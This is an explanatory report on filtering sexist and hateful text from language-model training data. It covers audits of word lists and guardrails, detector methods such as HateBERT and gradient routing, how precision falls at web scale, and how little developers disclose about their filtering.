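The test counted only people well known enough to be in the database, so it missed anonymous patients, victims of abuse and ordinary women writing about their own lives. The C4 list seems most likely to delete these people's text by mistake. The researchers also didn't have anyone judge whether the deleted sentences were harmful, so the removal rates don't show how often the filters were right.

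### What two readers would have kept

Stranisci and colleagues addressed both limits in their June 2026 audit. They again used Common Crawl pages, but searched for words describing gender or nationality as well as for names. They tested four filters: the C4 list, the Hatebase list, Dolma's detector and HateBERT, a model trained on posts from banned Reddit communities. They also tested three guardrails, models that developers normally use to screen an assistant's prompts and answers. Guardrails could also filter a corpus, though more slowly than a word list.

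| System | Sentences mentioning men | Sentences mentioning women |
|---|---|---|
| C4 word list | 47.3% | 61.4% |
| Hatebase word list | 6.0% | 6.0% |
| Dolma's fastText detector | 23.5% | 25.5% |
| HateBERT | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Llama Guard 3 (guardrail) | 19.4% | 30.1% |
| MD-Judge (guardrail) | 31.3% | 43.3% |
| Qwen3Guard (guardrail) | 42.1% | 56.5% |

The C4 list and all three guardrails flagged sentences about women significantly more often than sentences about men. The other three filters showed little or no difference. The C4 list and the guardrails also flagged sentences mentioning transgender people more often than those mentioning cisgender people.

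The percentages are so high because the researchers didn't use ordinary text. They report calculating the rates on 72,659 sentences that at least one of the four filters had flagged. If so, the four rates for each group should add up to at least 100 percent, but they add up to only 77 percent for men and 93 percent for women, so the calculation probably included some sentences that no filter had flagged. Either way, the table can't show how much of the web's text about women the filters would remove.

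The gap also has two possible explanations. A system might react to the word "woman" itself, or sentences about women might more often have sexual content, for example because they come from escort advertisements. Replacing "woman" with "man" in the same sentences and running the systems again would help separate the two, but the audit didn't include this test.

The 500 sentences that the two linguistics students judged, with only moderate agreement, came from this audit. The students decided whether to remove each sentence and could also describe the harm that keeping or removing it might cause. They would have kept 88.5 percent of the sentences that a filter had flagged and 91.3 percent of those that a guardrail had flagged. If their judgements are correct, the filters' precision on this sample was 11.5 percent.

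Automated systems flagged one sentence that the students would have kept, about how audiences in the early 1970s reacted to a Black woman singing about sexual gratification. The students most often wanted to keep sentences because they contained practical information. They gave this reason for 76 sentences, including one about how doctors examine warts, which Dolma's detector had flagged. They wanted to keep another 54 for their political viewpoint and 16 because they were first-person testimony.

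The filters also missed text that the students would have removed. The students' most common reason, given for 41 sentences, was that the text treated sex workers as commodities. One of these sentences was an advertisement for webcam performers that all four filters had passed. The students didn't always agree about this kind of text, and they wanted to keep 22 sentences so that sex workers would remain visible in the data.

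The 11.5 percent figure doesn't apply to a whole corpus. The two readers were students on an internship, who can't represent the public, and they weren't judging sexism alone. The audit also overrepresented sentences on which the automated systems disagreed. These are probably less clearly harmful than sentences every system flags, so the filters' precision on ordinary flagged text could well be higher. But the readers rejected such a large majority of the filters' decisions that the audit still gives good reason to doubt that most flagged text is harmful.

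### What developers disclose

Outsiders can't run this kind of test on most current models, because developers rarely publish their filters or say what they removed. Stranisci and Hardmeier's survey of 55 reports suggests that withholding these details has become more common. The makers of early models such as BERT mostly relied on trusted sources, such as Wikipedia and books, and did not filter for harm. Some later developers published both their filters and the filtered data, but recent reports tend to describe filtering only in general terms.

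The survey's summary table covers 37 models or families of models. Ten of their reports don't mention filtering for harm, including those for GPT-4, Claude, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok-2. (Two of the ten, Alpaca and Zephyr, are adaptations of models that other developers had pretrained, so their makers had no pretraining corpus to filter.) For four more, including Gemini and Llama 3, filtering relies on the developer's own safety policy. The table lists only six as using a toxicity detector, a word list or similar rules, or a list of blocked sites. Even these descriptions can be vague. The report on Google's Gemma mentions only "heuristics and model-based classifiers" for removing harmful or low-quality content.

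Those reports are at least a year old, and European law has since required more disclosure. Companies that offer general-purpose models in the European Union must publish a summary of their training data, using the form in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). Enforcement began in August 2026.

The summaries from two leading companies contain little about hateful text and nothing about sexism. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes the training text as "filtered for quality and safety" and adds that the company may use keyword rules and classifiers to remove illegal content. Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026), which covers the Gemini 3 Pro family, lists pornographic and violent content and child sexual abuse material as examples of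 what the company's filters may remove. The form for these summaries has a section on illegal content but none on legal content that might be harmful. Most sexist text is legal, so a company can complete the form without mentioning it.

Other summaries are vague too. *GPAI Training Transparency*, a tracker run by the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, found 80 such summaries and criticises them for vague and incomplete information.

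*When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* describes most pretraining as relying on simple filters, such as lists of blocked sites or profanities, that remove only a small amount of harmful content.

A company that doesn't mention filtering for sexism may still remove some of it. For example, a general safety classifier would probably catch many threats and degrading insults. But without access to the filter or the deleted text, outsiders can't tell whether the filter also removes medical advice and testimony, or leaves polite sexism in place.

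Developers who relied on Perspective will soon need a replacement. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives December 31, 2026 as the service's end date and February as the last month for usage requests. As of early December, existing users can still score text, but Jigsaw won't help them move to another tool. Hartmann and colleagues have published Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts, so researchers can still compare new detectors with it.

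The obvious replacements have some of the same weaknesses. Detoxify, the most widely used open alternative, was trained on Jigsaw's data and so shares much of the same definition of toxicity. According to its documentation, it treats profanity as toxic whatever the author's tone or intention. OpenAI's moderation tool has fixed categories. The company can also change the underlying model without changing its name, so the same threshold may not always delete the same text.

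Guardrails such as Llama Guard and Google's ShieldGemma are more flexible, because a developer can give them a written policy to apply. The policy could define sexism to include polite forms, and exempt testimony and criticism. Hartmann and colleagues point out that this leaves the definition to whoever writes the policy, and that developers often don't keep careful records of changes to these instructions.

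## Why a detector needs the knowledge that the filter is meant to remove

A developer can write a policy that defines polite sexism, but a guardrail can apply the policy only if it has already learned from text what polite sexism looks like. Filtering therefore looks circular, because keeping sexist text out of one model's training data requires another model that was trained on some.

This objection is that a detector must learn from sexist text to recognise sexism that contains no obvious insult, and that it also picks up prejudices from its training text, which skew its errors against particular groups. The most serious claim is that a model trained on cleaned text is worse at recognising sexism, so each round of cleaning makes the next less effective.

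### Learning to recognise sexism

Khan and colleagues discuss the comment "Thank you for all the women who are still sensible". It contains no insult and is worded almost the same as "Thank you for all the volunteers who are still here". To see the difference, a reader has to notice that the first comment implies most women aren't sensible, which is easier for someone who already knows that stereotype.

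Labelled examples teach a detector some of this, but there are few of them. EDOS contains only 91 backhanded compliments. Before using the labelled examples, researchers therefore often continue a language model's training on unlabelled text from places where abuse is common. They hide some of the words, and the model learns to predict them from the rest.

Caselli, Basile and colleagues (2021), in *HateBERT*, continued training BERT, a general language model from Google, on 1.48 million comments from banned Reddit communities. Only about 17 percent of the comments they collected contained a word that a dictionary rated as highly offensive, so the model was trained on a lot of text that a word list would have missed.

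To see what had changed, the researchers had both models fill in the blank in "Women are ___". BERT's top three answers were "excluded", "encouraged" and "included". HateBERT's were "stupid", "dumb" and "idiots". Caselli and colleagues call HateBERT "intrinsically biased". Nobody would want these answers from an assistant, but a detector can use the same knowledge to recognise abuse.

The knowledge helped only modestly. Caselli and colleagues trained both models on three sets of labelled tweets and measured F1, averaged over the two classes.

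| Labelled tweets | BERT | HateBERT |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive language | 0.803 | 0.809 |
| Abusive language | 0.727 | 0.765 |
| Hate speech against women and migrants | 0.480 | 0.516 |

BERT was trained mostly on Wikipedia and books, yet after seeing several thousand labelled examples it detected offensive language almost as well as HateBERT. A detector for overt abuse may therefore need much less exposure to abuse than the circularity objection implies. Exposure also doesn't guarantee a useful filter, since HateBERT flagged almost nothing in the audit by Stranisci and colleagues.

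Developers of sexism detectors have used the same approach. *Stanford MLab at SemEval-2023 Task 10* (2023) describes a system that used HateBERT to sort sexist comments into the four EDOS categories. Khan and colleagues further trained two general models on 2 million unlabelled posts from Gab and Reddit, hiding 15 percent of the tokens. They made ten passes through the posts and saw no significant improvement after that.

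Khan and colleagues also had a language model write new sexist comments for the rarer types. They gave it a definition and an example of each type and asked for variations in the style of informal posts. These comments and a method for combining several detectors' votes together raised the average F1 on the eleven types by 4.1 points. Generating comments reduces the need to collect real ones, but the model that writes them must have learned enough about sexism to imitate it.

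### Scoring a document by what might follow it

*Mitigating harm in language models with conditional-likelihood filtration* (Ngo, Raterink and colleagues, 2021) describes a filter that needs no labelled examples. The researchers, at the AI company Cohere, wrote short hostile statements called trigger phrases, such as "Black people are inferior to white people." They added each phrase to an excerpt from the start of a document and calculated how likely a language model was to produce the phrase after that excerpt. A hostile phrase should be more likely after a hostile document than after a harmless one.

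For a document *d* and a phrase *t* made up of *n* tokens, the score is

score = (1/*n*) × [log *p*(*t*₁ | *d*) + log *p*(*t*₂ | *d*, *t*₁) + … + log *p*(*t*ₙ | *d*, *t*₁, …, *t*ₙ₋₁)],

where each *p* is the probability that the model gives to the next token of the phrase after reading the document and the phrase so far. The paper writes the probability only as *p*(*t* | *d*). Dividing by *n* is an inference from its published scores, which are close to −4 and would be implausibly high as totals for a whole sentence. The filter deletes a document if its score for any phrase is above −4.0.

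The invented example below uses the phrase "Women cannot lead." and treats each word and the full stop as one token.

| Document | "Women" | "cannot" | "lead" | "." | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essay arguing that politics is men's work | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.5 | −2.48 | Delete |
| Article rebutting that essay | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.4 | −2.96 | Delete |
| Bread recipe | 0.0001 | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.3 | −5.48 | Keep |

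The essay scores higher than the recipe because the model has learned which claims tend to accompany such essays. A model that had never been trained on anything similar might give the phrase almost the same probability after both. Ngo and colleagues therefore used a model they had trained on 366 gigabytes of web text without applying their filter, although some of this text came from C4, whose standard version had already been filtered with a word list. The model had 1.5 billion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. Models with 128 million and 355 million parameters didn't reliably find text related to the phrases, so the method also needs a capable model.

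The filter deletes the article in the example because the score reflects a document's subject as well as its attitude. Ngo and colleagues' filter had the same problem. Eleven people at the company read a sample of documents and judged 9.4 percent of those marked for deletion to be harmful, compared with 0.7 percent of those marked to keep. But 83 percent of the documents marked for deletion were harmless, and another 6 percent criticised harmful views or discussed them neutrally. One page the filter removed contained a newspaper's rules for keeping readers' comments civil.

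The method also seems to work less well for sexism. Ngo and colleagues report that phrases about politics found harmful text more effectively than phrases about sexism or homophobia, though the four phrases for which they publish results concern race, immigration and politics. They suggest that this is because their corpus contained too much news from 2011 to 2020. If so, a model learns to recognise the kinds of hostility its corpus covers well, and one trained on a lot of political news may learn little about sexism.

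### Why the errors are not random

Skewed mistakes in a detector are worse than random ones because they can remove much of what a corpus contains about one group of people, while random mistakes would delete a little harmless text on every subject. Davani, Atari and colleagues (2021), in *Hate Speech Classifiers Learn Human-Like Social Stereotypes*, describe how a detector can acquire such a skew either from the representations it learned in pretraining or from the people who labelled its examples.

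Researchers asked 857 American adults to rate eight groups, including women, Muslims and immigrants, for warmth and competence, and then to decide which of 56 Gab posts about these groups were hate speech. For each extra point of competence they gave a group on an eight-point scale, participants labelled about 3 percent more of the posts about that group as hate speech. The effect is small, but it suggests that people are less likely to notice attacks on a group they consider less competent.

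The researchers then trained a BERT-based detector 100 times on different random portions of the labelled Gab posts that *Dealing with Disagreements* also used. They measured stereotypes in language by using a separate set of word representations to calculate how close each group's name was to words for competence and warmth. The detector wrongly flagged more posts that mentioned groups whose names were further from those words. It flagged every harmless post that mentioned "bisexual" but only 3 percent of those that mentioned "Buddhist". Some groups appeared in very few posts, so the most extreme rates are unreliable.

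This correlation doesn't show that stereotypes caused the errors. People on Gab may attack some groups more often, in which case a detector could learn to treat those groups' names as signs of hate speech whatever the annotators believed. Davani and colleagues cite earlier research in which models trained on social media tended to flag "I am gay" because so many posts containing "gay" were hateful. Either way, collecting more posts from the same site wouldn't remove the skew.

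The June 2026 audit by Stranisci and colleagues found a much larger gap in a current guardrail, Llama Guard 3, which flagged 95.9 percent of sentences that mentioned Central Americans, compared with 26.2 percent for other regions. The C4 word list flagged 99.3 percent of the same sentences, so most of them probably contained sexual words, and Llama Guard 3 may have flagged them for those words instead of the nationality. GPT-5.6 Terra's tendency to flag harmless religious advice as sexist is also a skewed error, though its cause is unknown.

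### Removing gender from word representations

Ideally, a developer could remove a detector's prejudices and keep its knowledge. Researchers tried something similar with word embeddings, an older way of representing each word as one fixed list of numbers.

Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, studied an embedding trained on Google News articles, with 300 numbers for each word. Subtracting one word's numbers from another's gives a direction, and similar relationships between words tend to have similar directions:

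man − woman ≈ king − queen.

The same arithmetic also produced

man − woman ≈ computer programmer − homemaker.

To remove such associations, the researchers took ten pairs of words, such as "she" and "he" or "mother" and "father", and found the single direction *g* that best captured the differences within the pairs. For each word *w* that isn't gendered by definition, they subtracted the part that lay along *g* and rescaled the result to length 1:

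new *w* = (*w* − (*w* · *g*)*g*) / ‖*w* − (*w* · *g*)*g*‖.

Suppose an embedding had only two numbers per word, the first for gender and the second for everything else. If "nurse" was (0.6, 0.8), subtracting the gender part would give (0, 0.8), and rescaling to length 1 would give (0, 1). Bolukbasi and colleagues also adjusted pairs such as "she" and "he" so that "nurse" would be equally close to both.

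Bolukbasi and colleagues write that the biased embedding "contains sufficient information to reduce this bias". They found the gender direction used to correct the embedding by examining the embedding itself. An embedding with no trace of gender would not have contained that direction.

Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, showed that the correction left most of the bias in place. They took the 1,000 words with the strongest gender associations before the correction, 500 male and 500 female, and had an algorithm divide them into two clusters by similarity. The clusters matched the words' original associations with 99.9 percent accuracy before the correction and 92.5 percent after it. Chance would give about 50 percent. They also trained a classifier on 1,000 gendered words, and it predicted the original associations of 4,000 others with 98.3 percent accuracy before the correction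 and 88.9 percent after it.

The correction moved "nurse" away from "she" but left it close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher". In the two-number example, these words would still have similar second numbers, partly because the jobs are all associated with women. Gonen and Goldberg found the same problem with a later method that tried to confine gender to a single number during training. Its clusters still matched the words' gender associations with 85.6 percent accuracy.

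These tests used the most strongly gendered words, and current models have much more complex representations, so the percentages don't apply to a modern detector. But the experiments show that a bias can disappear from the measure researchers use to remove it and remain elsewhere. A detector corrected to treat "woman" and "man" alike could still flag too many harmless pages about childcare or cosmetics.

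Removing every gender association would also damage a sexism detector. The detector needs information about the stereotype that women are irrational to identify the sexism in a comment thanking "the sensible women". Ideally, it would recognise the stereotype without relying on it to judge harmless text, but subtracting a direction from the model's representations doesn't distinguish between these two uses.

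### Is the circle vicious?

The detector and the final model can be different models. A developer can build a detector from a model trained on unfiltered data, use it to clean a corpus, train a new language model on the result and keep the old detector for the next corpus. Because the detector doesn't have to come from a model trained on filtered data, this process avoids an endless regress in which every detector depends on an earlier one.

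The circle becomes a practical problem if the developer builds each new detector from the latest cleaned model. Experiments on toxicity, including those in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, suggest that such a detector would be weaker. As an invented example, suppose that every round starts with a fresh, uncleaned crawl and that the new detector has a recall of 0.5 + 0.4*x*, where *x* is the share of sexist documents in the previous round's crawl that stayed in the previous model's training data.

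| Round | Sexist documents in the previous model's data | Detector's recall | Sexist documents left after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 90% | 10% |
| 2 | 10% | 54% | 46% |
| 3 | 46% | 68% | 32% |
| 4 | 32% | 63% | 37% |

Filtering gets much worse in the second round, then partly recovers because the weak filter leaves more sexist text for the next model to learn from. With this formula, the share of sexist text left behind settles at about 36 percent. If the developer reused the first detector instead, the share would stay at 10 percent. Nobody knows the real relationship between exposure and recall, but as long as less exposure means lower recall, the process tends to correct itself and doesn't end in a filter that finds nothing.

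An old detector becomes less effective as language changes. Ngo and colleagues point out that a model can't represent events after its training data ends, and the same is true of new slang. A detector trained before "marriage donkey" became an insult would probably miss it. So the developer has to keep training detectors on recent, unfiltered text. Any kind of sexism the detector misses will pass through the filter every time.

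Training such a detector need not take much computing power. Caselli and colleagues trained HateBERT in 18 days on a single graphics processor. HateBERT is smaller than the models that failed in Ngo and colleagues' experiments, but it learns from labelled examples, whereas the method in those experiments has to find hostile text without any. Someone must still store and share the abusive text. Caselli and colleagues decided to remove usernames and community names from the Reddit comments they released, partly because they couldn't obtain meaningful consent from the commenters.

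A developer can use a separate detector to filter the training data, but the final model may still need to recognize sexism itself. A moderator might ask it whether a comment is sexist, and a model that has read little sexism may answer badly. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) tested a related worry, that a model needs to know about a subject to refuse questions about it. They removed medical text from pretraining and then trained the models to refuse medical questions. The filtered models learned to refuse these questions better than an unfiltered model did.

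That result may not apply to sexism. To refuse a medical question, a model only has to identify it as medical, whereas recognising a backhanded compliment requires understanding what it implies. Rathi and Radford contrast their finding with earlier work on toxicity, in which filtering made it harder to train models to respond properly to toxic prompts.

### Letting the model sort its own training data

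A developer can also train the model on the sexist text but confine what it learns from that text to a part that can be removed later. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues proposed a method for this called *Gradient Routing* (2024). During training, a program uses the gradient to calculate how much to change each of the model's parameters in response to a piece of text. Gradient routing blocks some of these changes so that the chosen text mainly affects a small, reserved part of the model, which the developer deletes after training.

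Gradient routing still needs labels, but missing labels may matter less than they do with a filter. If a filter misses a document, the model learns from it normally. With gradient routing, the reserved part of the model first learns from labelled documents to predict a certain kind of text. It then also helps to predict similar unlabelled documents, which leaves less error for the rest of the model to correct, so the rest learns less from them. Cloud and colleagues call this effect absorption.

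They tested it on several tasks, none of which involved sexism:

- They trained a small model on children's stories and tried to remove what it learned from stories mentioning forests or trees. When some of these stories had no label, gradient routing removed more than filtering did, but it also made the model worse at predicting other stories.
- In a larger model, they confined learning about the single word "California" to one number in its representations. That number also became associated with "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", which they had not labelled.
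- They tried to remove knowledge of virology by labelling just 20 words, such as "virus" and "vaccine". After they deleted the reserved part and briefly retrained the model, its prediction error had risen by 0.18 on virology texts and by 0.03 on general web text.

They also separated handwritten digits into two groups inside an image model, and two behaviours in a program that moved around a simple grid.

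In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) developed an improved version called Selective Gradient Masking, which divides the training text into three groups.

| Pile | What happens during training |
|---|---|
| Labelled as the target | Only the reserved part changes |
| Labelled as harmless | The program switches the reserved part off, and only the rest changes |
| Unlabelled | The whole model is active and can change |

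Shilov and colleagues first trained a model with 64 million parameters on children's stories in English and Spanish, and tried to remove the Spanish. In one run they left 20 percent of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After they deleted the part of the model reserved for Spanish, the model performed about as well on Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens. In effect, less than 1 percent of the unlabelled Spanish had leaked into the rest of the model. If a filter had missed the same text, the figure would have been 100 percent by definition.

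They also measured how strongly new, unlabelled sentences would change each part of a model trained with complete labels. Spanish sentences mainly affected the reserved part and English sentences mainly affected the rest, so the model was to some extent sorting the new text without labels. Leakage was lower in larger models, although the largest one tested was still tiny by current standards.

In a second, more realistic test, Shilov and colleagues trained a model with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia and tried to remove its knowledge of biology using the site's automatic topic labels. The labels missed some of the biology in articles on other subjects. At any given level of general knowledge, the new method left the model with less knowledge of biology than filtering did, even when the filter also removed articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment. The new method needed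 about 5 or 6 percent more computation to reach the same general performance.

Using this method on sexism would still be circular, because the model would have to learn from sexist text before the developer could remove what it had learned. But the circularity would be easier to manage because, as Shilov and colleagues point out, one training run produces two models, one with the reserved part and one without it. A developer could release the model without the reserved part and use the other to build a detector for the next corpus, without training a separate uncleaned model.

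Sexism would probably be harder to separate than Spanish or biology, which have distinctive vocabularies, because polite sexism uses the same words as ordinary text about women. Cloud and colleagues chose which words to confine without considering the surrounding text, and they acknowledge that some problems may require more context. A complaint about sexism also resembles the sexism it quotes, so the reserved part might absorb what the model learns from victims' accounts and feminist criticism. The developer would then delete that knowledge along with the sexism.

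The missing labels would also differ from those in the Spanish experiment, where the unlabelled text resembled the labelled text. A sexism detector would tend to label open insults and miss condescending praise, so the reserved part would learn mostly from insults. The "California" experiment suggests that absorption can spread to related material, but "Oregon" appears in much the same contexts as "California". Condescending praise and open insults often share little wording, and none of these experiments tested whether absorption would extend from one to the other.

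## Errors and costs at the scale of the web

A developer who filters a corpus or uses gradient routing needs a detector that can label billions of documents. An example with invented rates shows how the detector's errors add up. Suppose a corpus has 10 billion documents, about the size of Olmo 3's web pool after deduplication, and 1 percent of them are sexist. Suppose also that the detector catches 80 percent of the sexist documents and wrongly flags 2 percent of the others.

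The filter deletes 80 million sexist documents and 198 million that are not sexist, and it leaves 20 million sexist documents in the corpus. Its precision is 80/278, or about 29 percent. If the detector wrongly flagged 0.1 percent of the non-sexist documents, the filter would delete 9.9 million of them, and its precision would be about 89 percent.

The 2 percent rate does so much damage because there are 99 other documents for every sexist one. Let *r* be the detector's recall, *f* its false-alarm rate (the share of other documents that it flags) and *s* the share of documents that are sexist. Then

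precision = *rs* / (*rs* + *f*(1 − *s*)).

With recall fixed at 80 percent, this gives the following values.

| Share of documents that are sexist | Precision with 2% false alarms | Precision with 0.1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 24% | 93% | 99.6% |
| 1% | 29% | 89% |
| 0.1% | 4% | 44% |

If one document in a hundred is sexist, a filter must wrongly flag less than about 0.8 percent of the other documents for even half of its deletions to be correct. If one in a thousand is sexist, the limit is about 0.08 percent. Raising the threshold for deletion would reduce false alarms, but polite sexism would probably be among the first things the filter missed.

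Rates this low are also hard to measure. A detector that raises no false alarms on 1,000 harmless test documents could still wrongly flag about 0.3 percent of harmless documents, which would mean 30 million wrongful deletions in this corpus.

Removing 198 million harmless documents would cut the harmless text by only 2 percent. The loss matters more if it falls mainly on particular subjects or groups, as it did with the C4 word list.

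### Test sets and the web

The 24 percent in the table is the share of sexist comments in EDOS, the dataset that Kirk and colleagues built largely from forums where they expected to find sexism. Collecting text this way gives a detector enough examples to learn from, but it makes precision look much higher than it would be on ordinary text, where sexism is rarer. According to *NaijaHate* (2024), hateful posts make up 31 percent of English hate speech datasets but only 0.16 percent of Nigerian tweets.

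*HateDay* (Tonneau, Liu and colleagues, 2024) measured how well hate speech detectors work outside their test sets. The team randomly sampled 20,000 tweets from the same day in September 2022 for each of eight languages and four English-speaking countries. Three annotators labelled every tweet. On average, 0.7 percent were hateful.

The researchers then ran publicly available detectors on these tweets, on existing academic datasets and on HateCheck, a set of test cases built around known difficulties. Average precision, which summarises a detector's precision across all levels of recall, was 87.2 percent on HateCheck, 40 percent on the academic datasets and 9.4 percent on the random tweets. A detector that ranked the tweets at random would score roughly 0.7 percent, so the detectors did better than chance, but none reached 50 percent precision and 50 percent recall at the same time in any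 language or country.

Part of this drop occurs because average precision falls when hateful posts are rarer, even if the detector distinguishes them from other posts equally well. But the detectors had also learned from a mixture of text that didn't match what they were tested on. They did better where the groups attacked in the academic datasets matched the groups attacked on Twitter, while the amount of training data had no clear effect. In seven of the twelve samples, hatred based on gender was overrepresented among the posts the detectors missed. Many of the posts wrongly flagged as hateful were merely offensive, and others quoted hate speech without endorsing it.

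These detectors date from 2024 or earlier, and hate speech is a narrower category than sexism. Sexist text may be more common on the web than hateful tweets were on Twitter, which would raise precision, but much of it is harder to recognise.

*A Dataset for Misogyny Detection in Polish Social Media* (Gajewska, 2026) provides more direct evidence about sexism. Gajewska collected 867 Facebook comments about Anna Lewandowska, a Polish influencer. Two language models labeled the comments, and an expert settled their disagreements. Nearly half of the comments were misogynistic or expressed stereotypes about women. Gajewska then tested two detectors trained on a general dataset of harmful posts from Wykop, a Polish social network.

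| Base model | Trained and tested on general harm | Trained on general harm, tested on misogyny | Trained and tested on misogyny |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polish BERT | 0.875 | 0.568 | 0.753 |
| HerBERT | 0.830 | 0.507 | 0.760 |

The figures are F1 scores, averaged over the harmful and harmless classes. Rarity can't explain the fall in the middle column, because about half the comments in the misogyny test were harmful. The same models did much better after training on similar comments, so the comments weren't simply too difficult. But both the kind of abuse and the website were new to the detectors, and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects. Each test set had 200 comments or fewer, so the exact figures are uncertain.

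Detectors trained on posts also don't match web pages in length, since they have usually learned to judge a sentence or two and a page may contain dozens. An analysis in *What's In My Big Data?* (2023) ran a toxicity detector, trained on text from Wikipedia and Twitter, on each sentence separately and counted a document as toxic if the detector flagged any sentence. This rule classified 5.75 percent of C4 as toxic, compared with 0.01 percent for a word-matching method.

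Some of those documents may really be toxic, but the rule also penalises long documents, as would deleting a document for any sexist passage. If the detector's errors are independent, it could flag only about one harmless sentence in 50,000 to keep wrongful deletions to 0.1 percent of harmless 50-sentence pages.

### Deleting the same share in every language

*Democratizing Open and Compliant LLMs for Global Language Environments* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) describes how the developers of Apertus, an open model from a group of Swiss institutions, built toxicity detectors for nine languages, including English, Chinese, German and Polish. They ran the detectors over web pages and deleted the 5 percent of documents with the highest scores in each language, rather than using a fixed score as the threshold. They exempted code, mathematics and two collections that other developers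 had already selected for educational content.

Most of the training examples came from the old books and newspapers that Arnett and colleagues had labelled to train Celadon, so the detectors learned mainly from historical documents but were used on web text. Detectors built from web text tend to fail on historical documents, and *Common Corpus* (2025), which describes the collection that includes those books and newspapers, cautions that Celadon itself may not work on web text without adaptation. For Chinese, the Apertus developers added the Weibo comments that Jiang and colleagues had labelled for sexism, so the Chinese detector probably had the most direct training on sexism.

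The developers counted a training example as toxic if it scored above 0 on any of Celadon's five scales. One scale covers violence, and more texts scored above 0 on it than on any other scale. Arnett and colleagues report that the model that produced the labels was very sensitive to any description of a violent event. A detector trained on these labels may therefore rank a history of a battle as more toxic than an essay on why women belong at home. Violent pages could then fill the 5 percent to be removed, leaving the essay in the training data.

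A fixed share does solve one problem. Harmful examples were scarce, so the developers balanced each training set to be half toxic and half harmless, and a detector trained this way overestimates how likely a real web page is to be toxic. If its scores are accurate probabilities for a half-toxic collection, the odds for a corpus in which a share *s* is toxic are

real odds = score / (1 − score) × *s* / (1 − *s*).

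When *s* is 1 percent, a score of 0.5 corresponds to a real probability of 1 percent, and a score of 0.99 to 50 percent. The developers deleted a fixed amount of the highest-scoring text, whatever the scores were, so they needed only the ranking to be right and knew in advance how much text they would lose.

When a filter removes a fixed percentage of documents, the amount deleted doesn't depend on how much of the text is harmful. In the 10-billion-document example, a 5 percent cut removes 500 million documents. Only 100 million are sexist, so even a perfect ranking would give a precision of 20 percent. If 10 percent of the corpus were sexist, the same cut would leave at least half of the sexist documents in the corpus.

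The right share to delete may also differ between languages. Tonneau and colleagues found that 1.0 percent of German tweets were hateful, compared with 0.4 percent of English ones. If web pages differed in the same way, deleting 5 percent of the pages in each language would remove proportionally more harmless text from English.

### Pages about a harm and harmful pages

In *Towards Safer Pretraining*, Mendu and colleagues (2025) tried to separate "toxic" pages, which promote a harm, from "topical" pages, which merely discuss it. A page that encourages anorexia is toxic, while a clinical guide to treating eating disorders is topical. Their scheme covers hate and violence, ideological harm (such as misinformation), sexual content, illegal activities and self-inflicted harm.

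The researchers wrote a detailed prompt and used it with OpenAI's GPT-4o to classify 3 million pages, 1 million from each of three sources. FineWeb, like C4, is a filtered corpus made from Common Crawl.

| Source | Toxic, any harm | Topical, any harm | Toxic, hate and violence | Topical, hate and violence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | 4.1% | 3.4% | 0.2% | 1.2% |
| C4 | 2.1% | 6.8% | 0.3% | 2.8% |
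| FineWeb | 3.9% | 10.6% | 0.3% | 3.5% |

For every page that promotes hate or violence, about six to twelve pages discuss it. A filter that recognised the subject perfectly but ignored the page's attitude to it would therefore have a precision of only 8 to 14 percent. The imbalance is larger in the two filtered corpora, which contain more news, health and legal pages and fewer shopping sites. The cleaning that developers already do can therefore increase the number of pages such a filter wrongly removes for each one it correctly removes.

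This scheme has no separate category for sexism. Calls for violence against women would fall under hate and violence, while a calm claim that women make poor leaders might count as ideological harm or not count at all. The proportions for sexism could therefore be different. Still, finding far more discussion of sexism than promotion of it would fit the French tweets that Chiril and colleagues labelled, where reports of sexism far outnumbered sexist remarks.

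Two experts labelled 491 pages to check the prompt. Its precision was 0.73 and its recall 0.61 for hate and violence, compared with 0.89 and 0.87 for sexual content. The researchers then used the prompt's labels to train HarmFormer, a smaller and cheaper detector that reads up to 1,024 tokens of each page.

| Harm | HarmFormer's precision | HarmFormer's recall |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 0.92 | 0.88 |
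| Self-inflicted harm | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Illegal activities | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| Ideological harm | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| Hate and violence | 0.59 | 0.44 |

The two categories closest to sexism have the lowest scores, and even those scores are probably higher than they would be on the open web. GPT-4o labelled the test pages, so the table measures agreement with GPT-4o, not with people. The researchers had also removed many harmless pages to balance the data, which raises precision.

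Most of the pages HarmFormer wrongly flagged were what the researchers call "reporting" pages, which describe an incident or repeat someone's hateful statement without supporting it. Detectors that classify single sentences also confuse mentioning hateful language with using it. HarmFormer made this mistake even when it could read several hundred words, which should give a detector more evidence of the writer's attitude.

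### The cost of running a detector

Larger models tend to understand context better, but a developer may not be able to afford to run one on every document. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes an attempt at Anthropic to remove information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from a corpus. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, given a written description of what to remove, had the highest F1 of the detectors they compared, 0.96, but was too expensive to run on the whole corpus. They instead used a much smaller model trained on labelled examples, which scored 0.94.

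The loss of only 0.02 in F1 was measured on an artificial test. The researchers had no labelled documents, so they made some by having language models answer harmless science questions and dangerous weapons questions. When they later added Sonnet as a second step after the small model, the filter stopped working, and a language model trained on the resulting data did slightly better on weapons questions than one trained on unfiltered data.

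Chen and colleagues suggest that real documents differed too much from the artificial ones, and that a prompt may not capture a subtle definition of harm as well as labelled examples do. Both problems could be worse for sexism, which is harder to define than weapons information.

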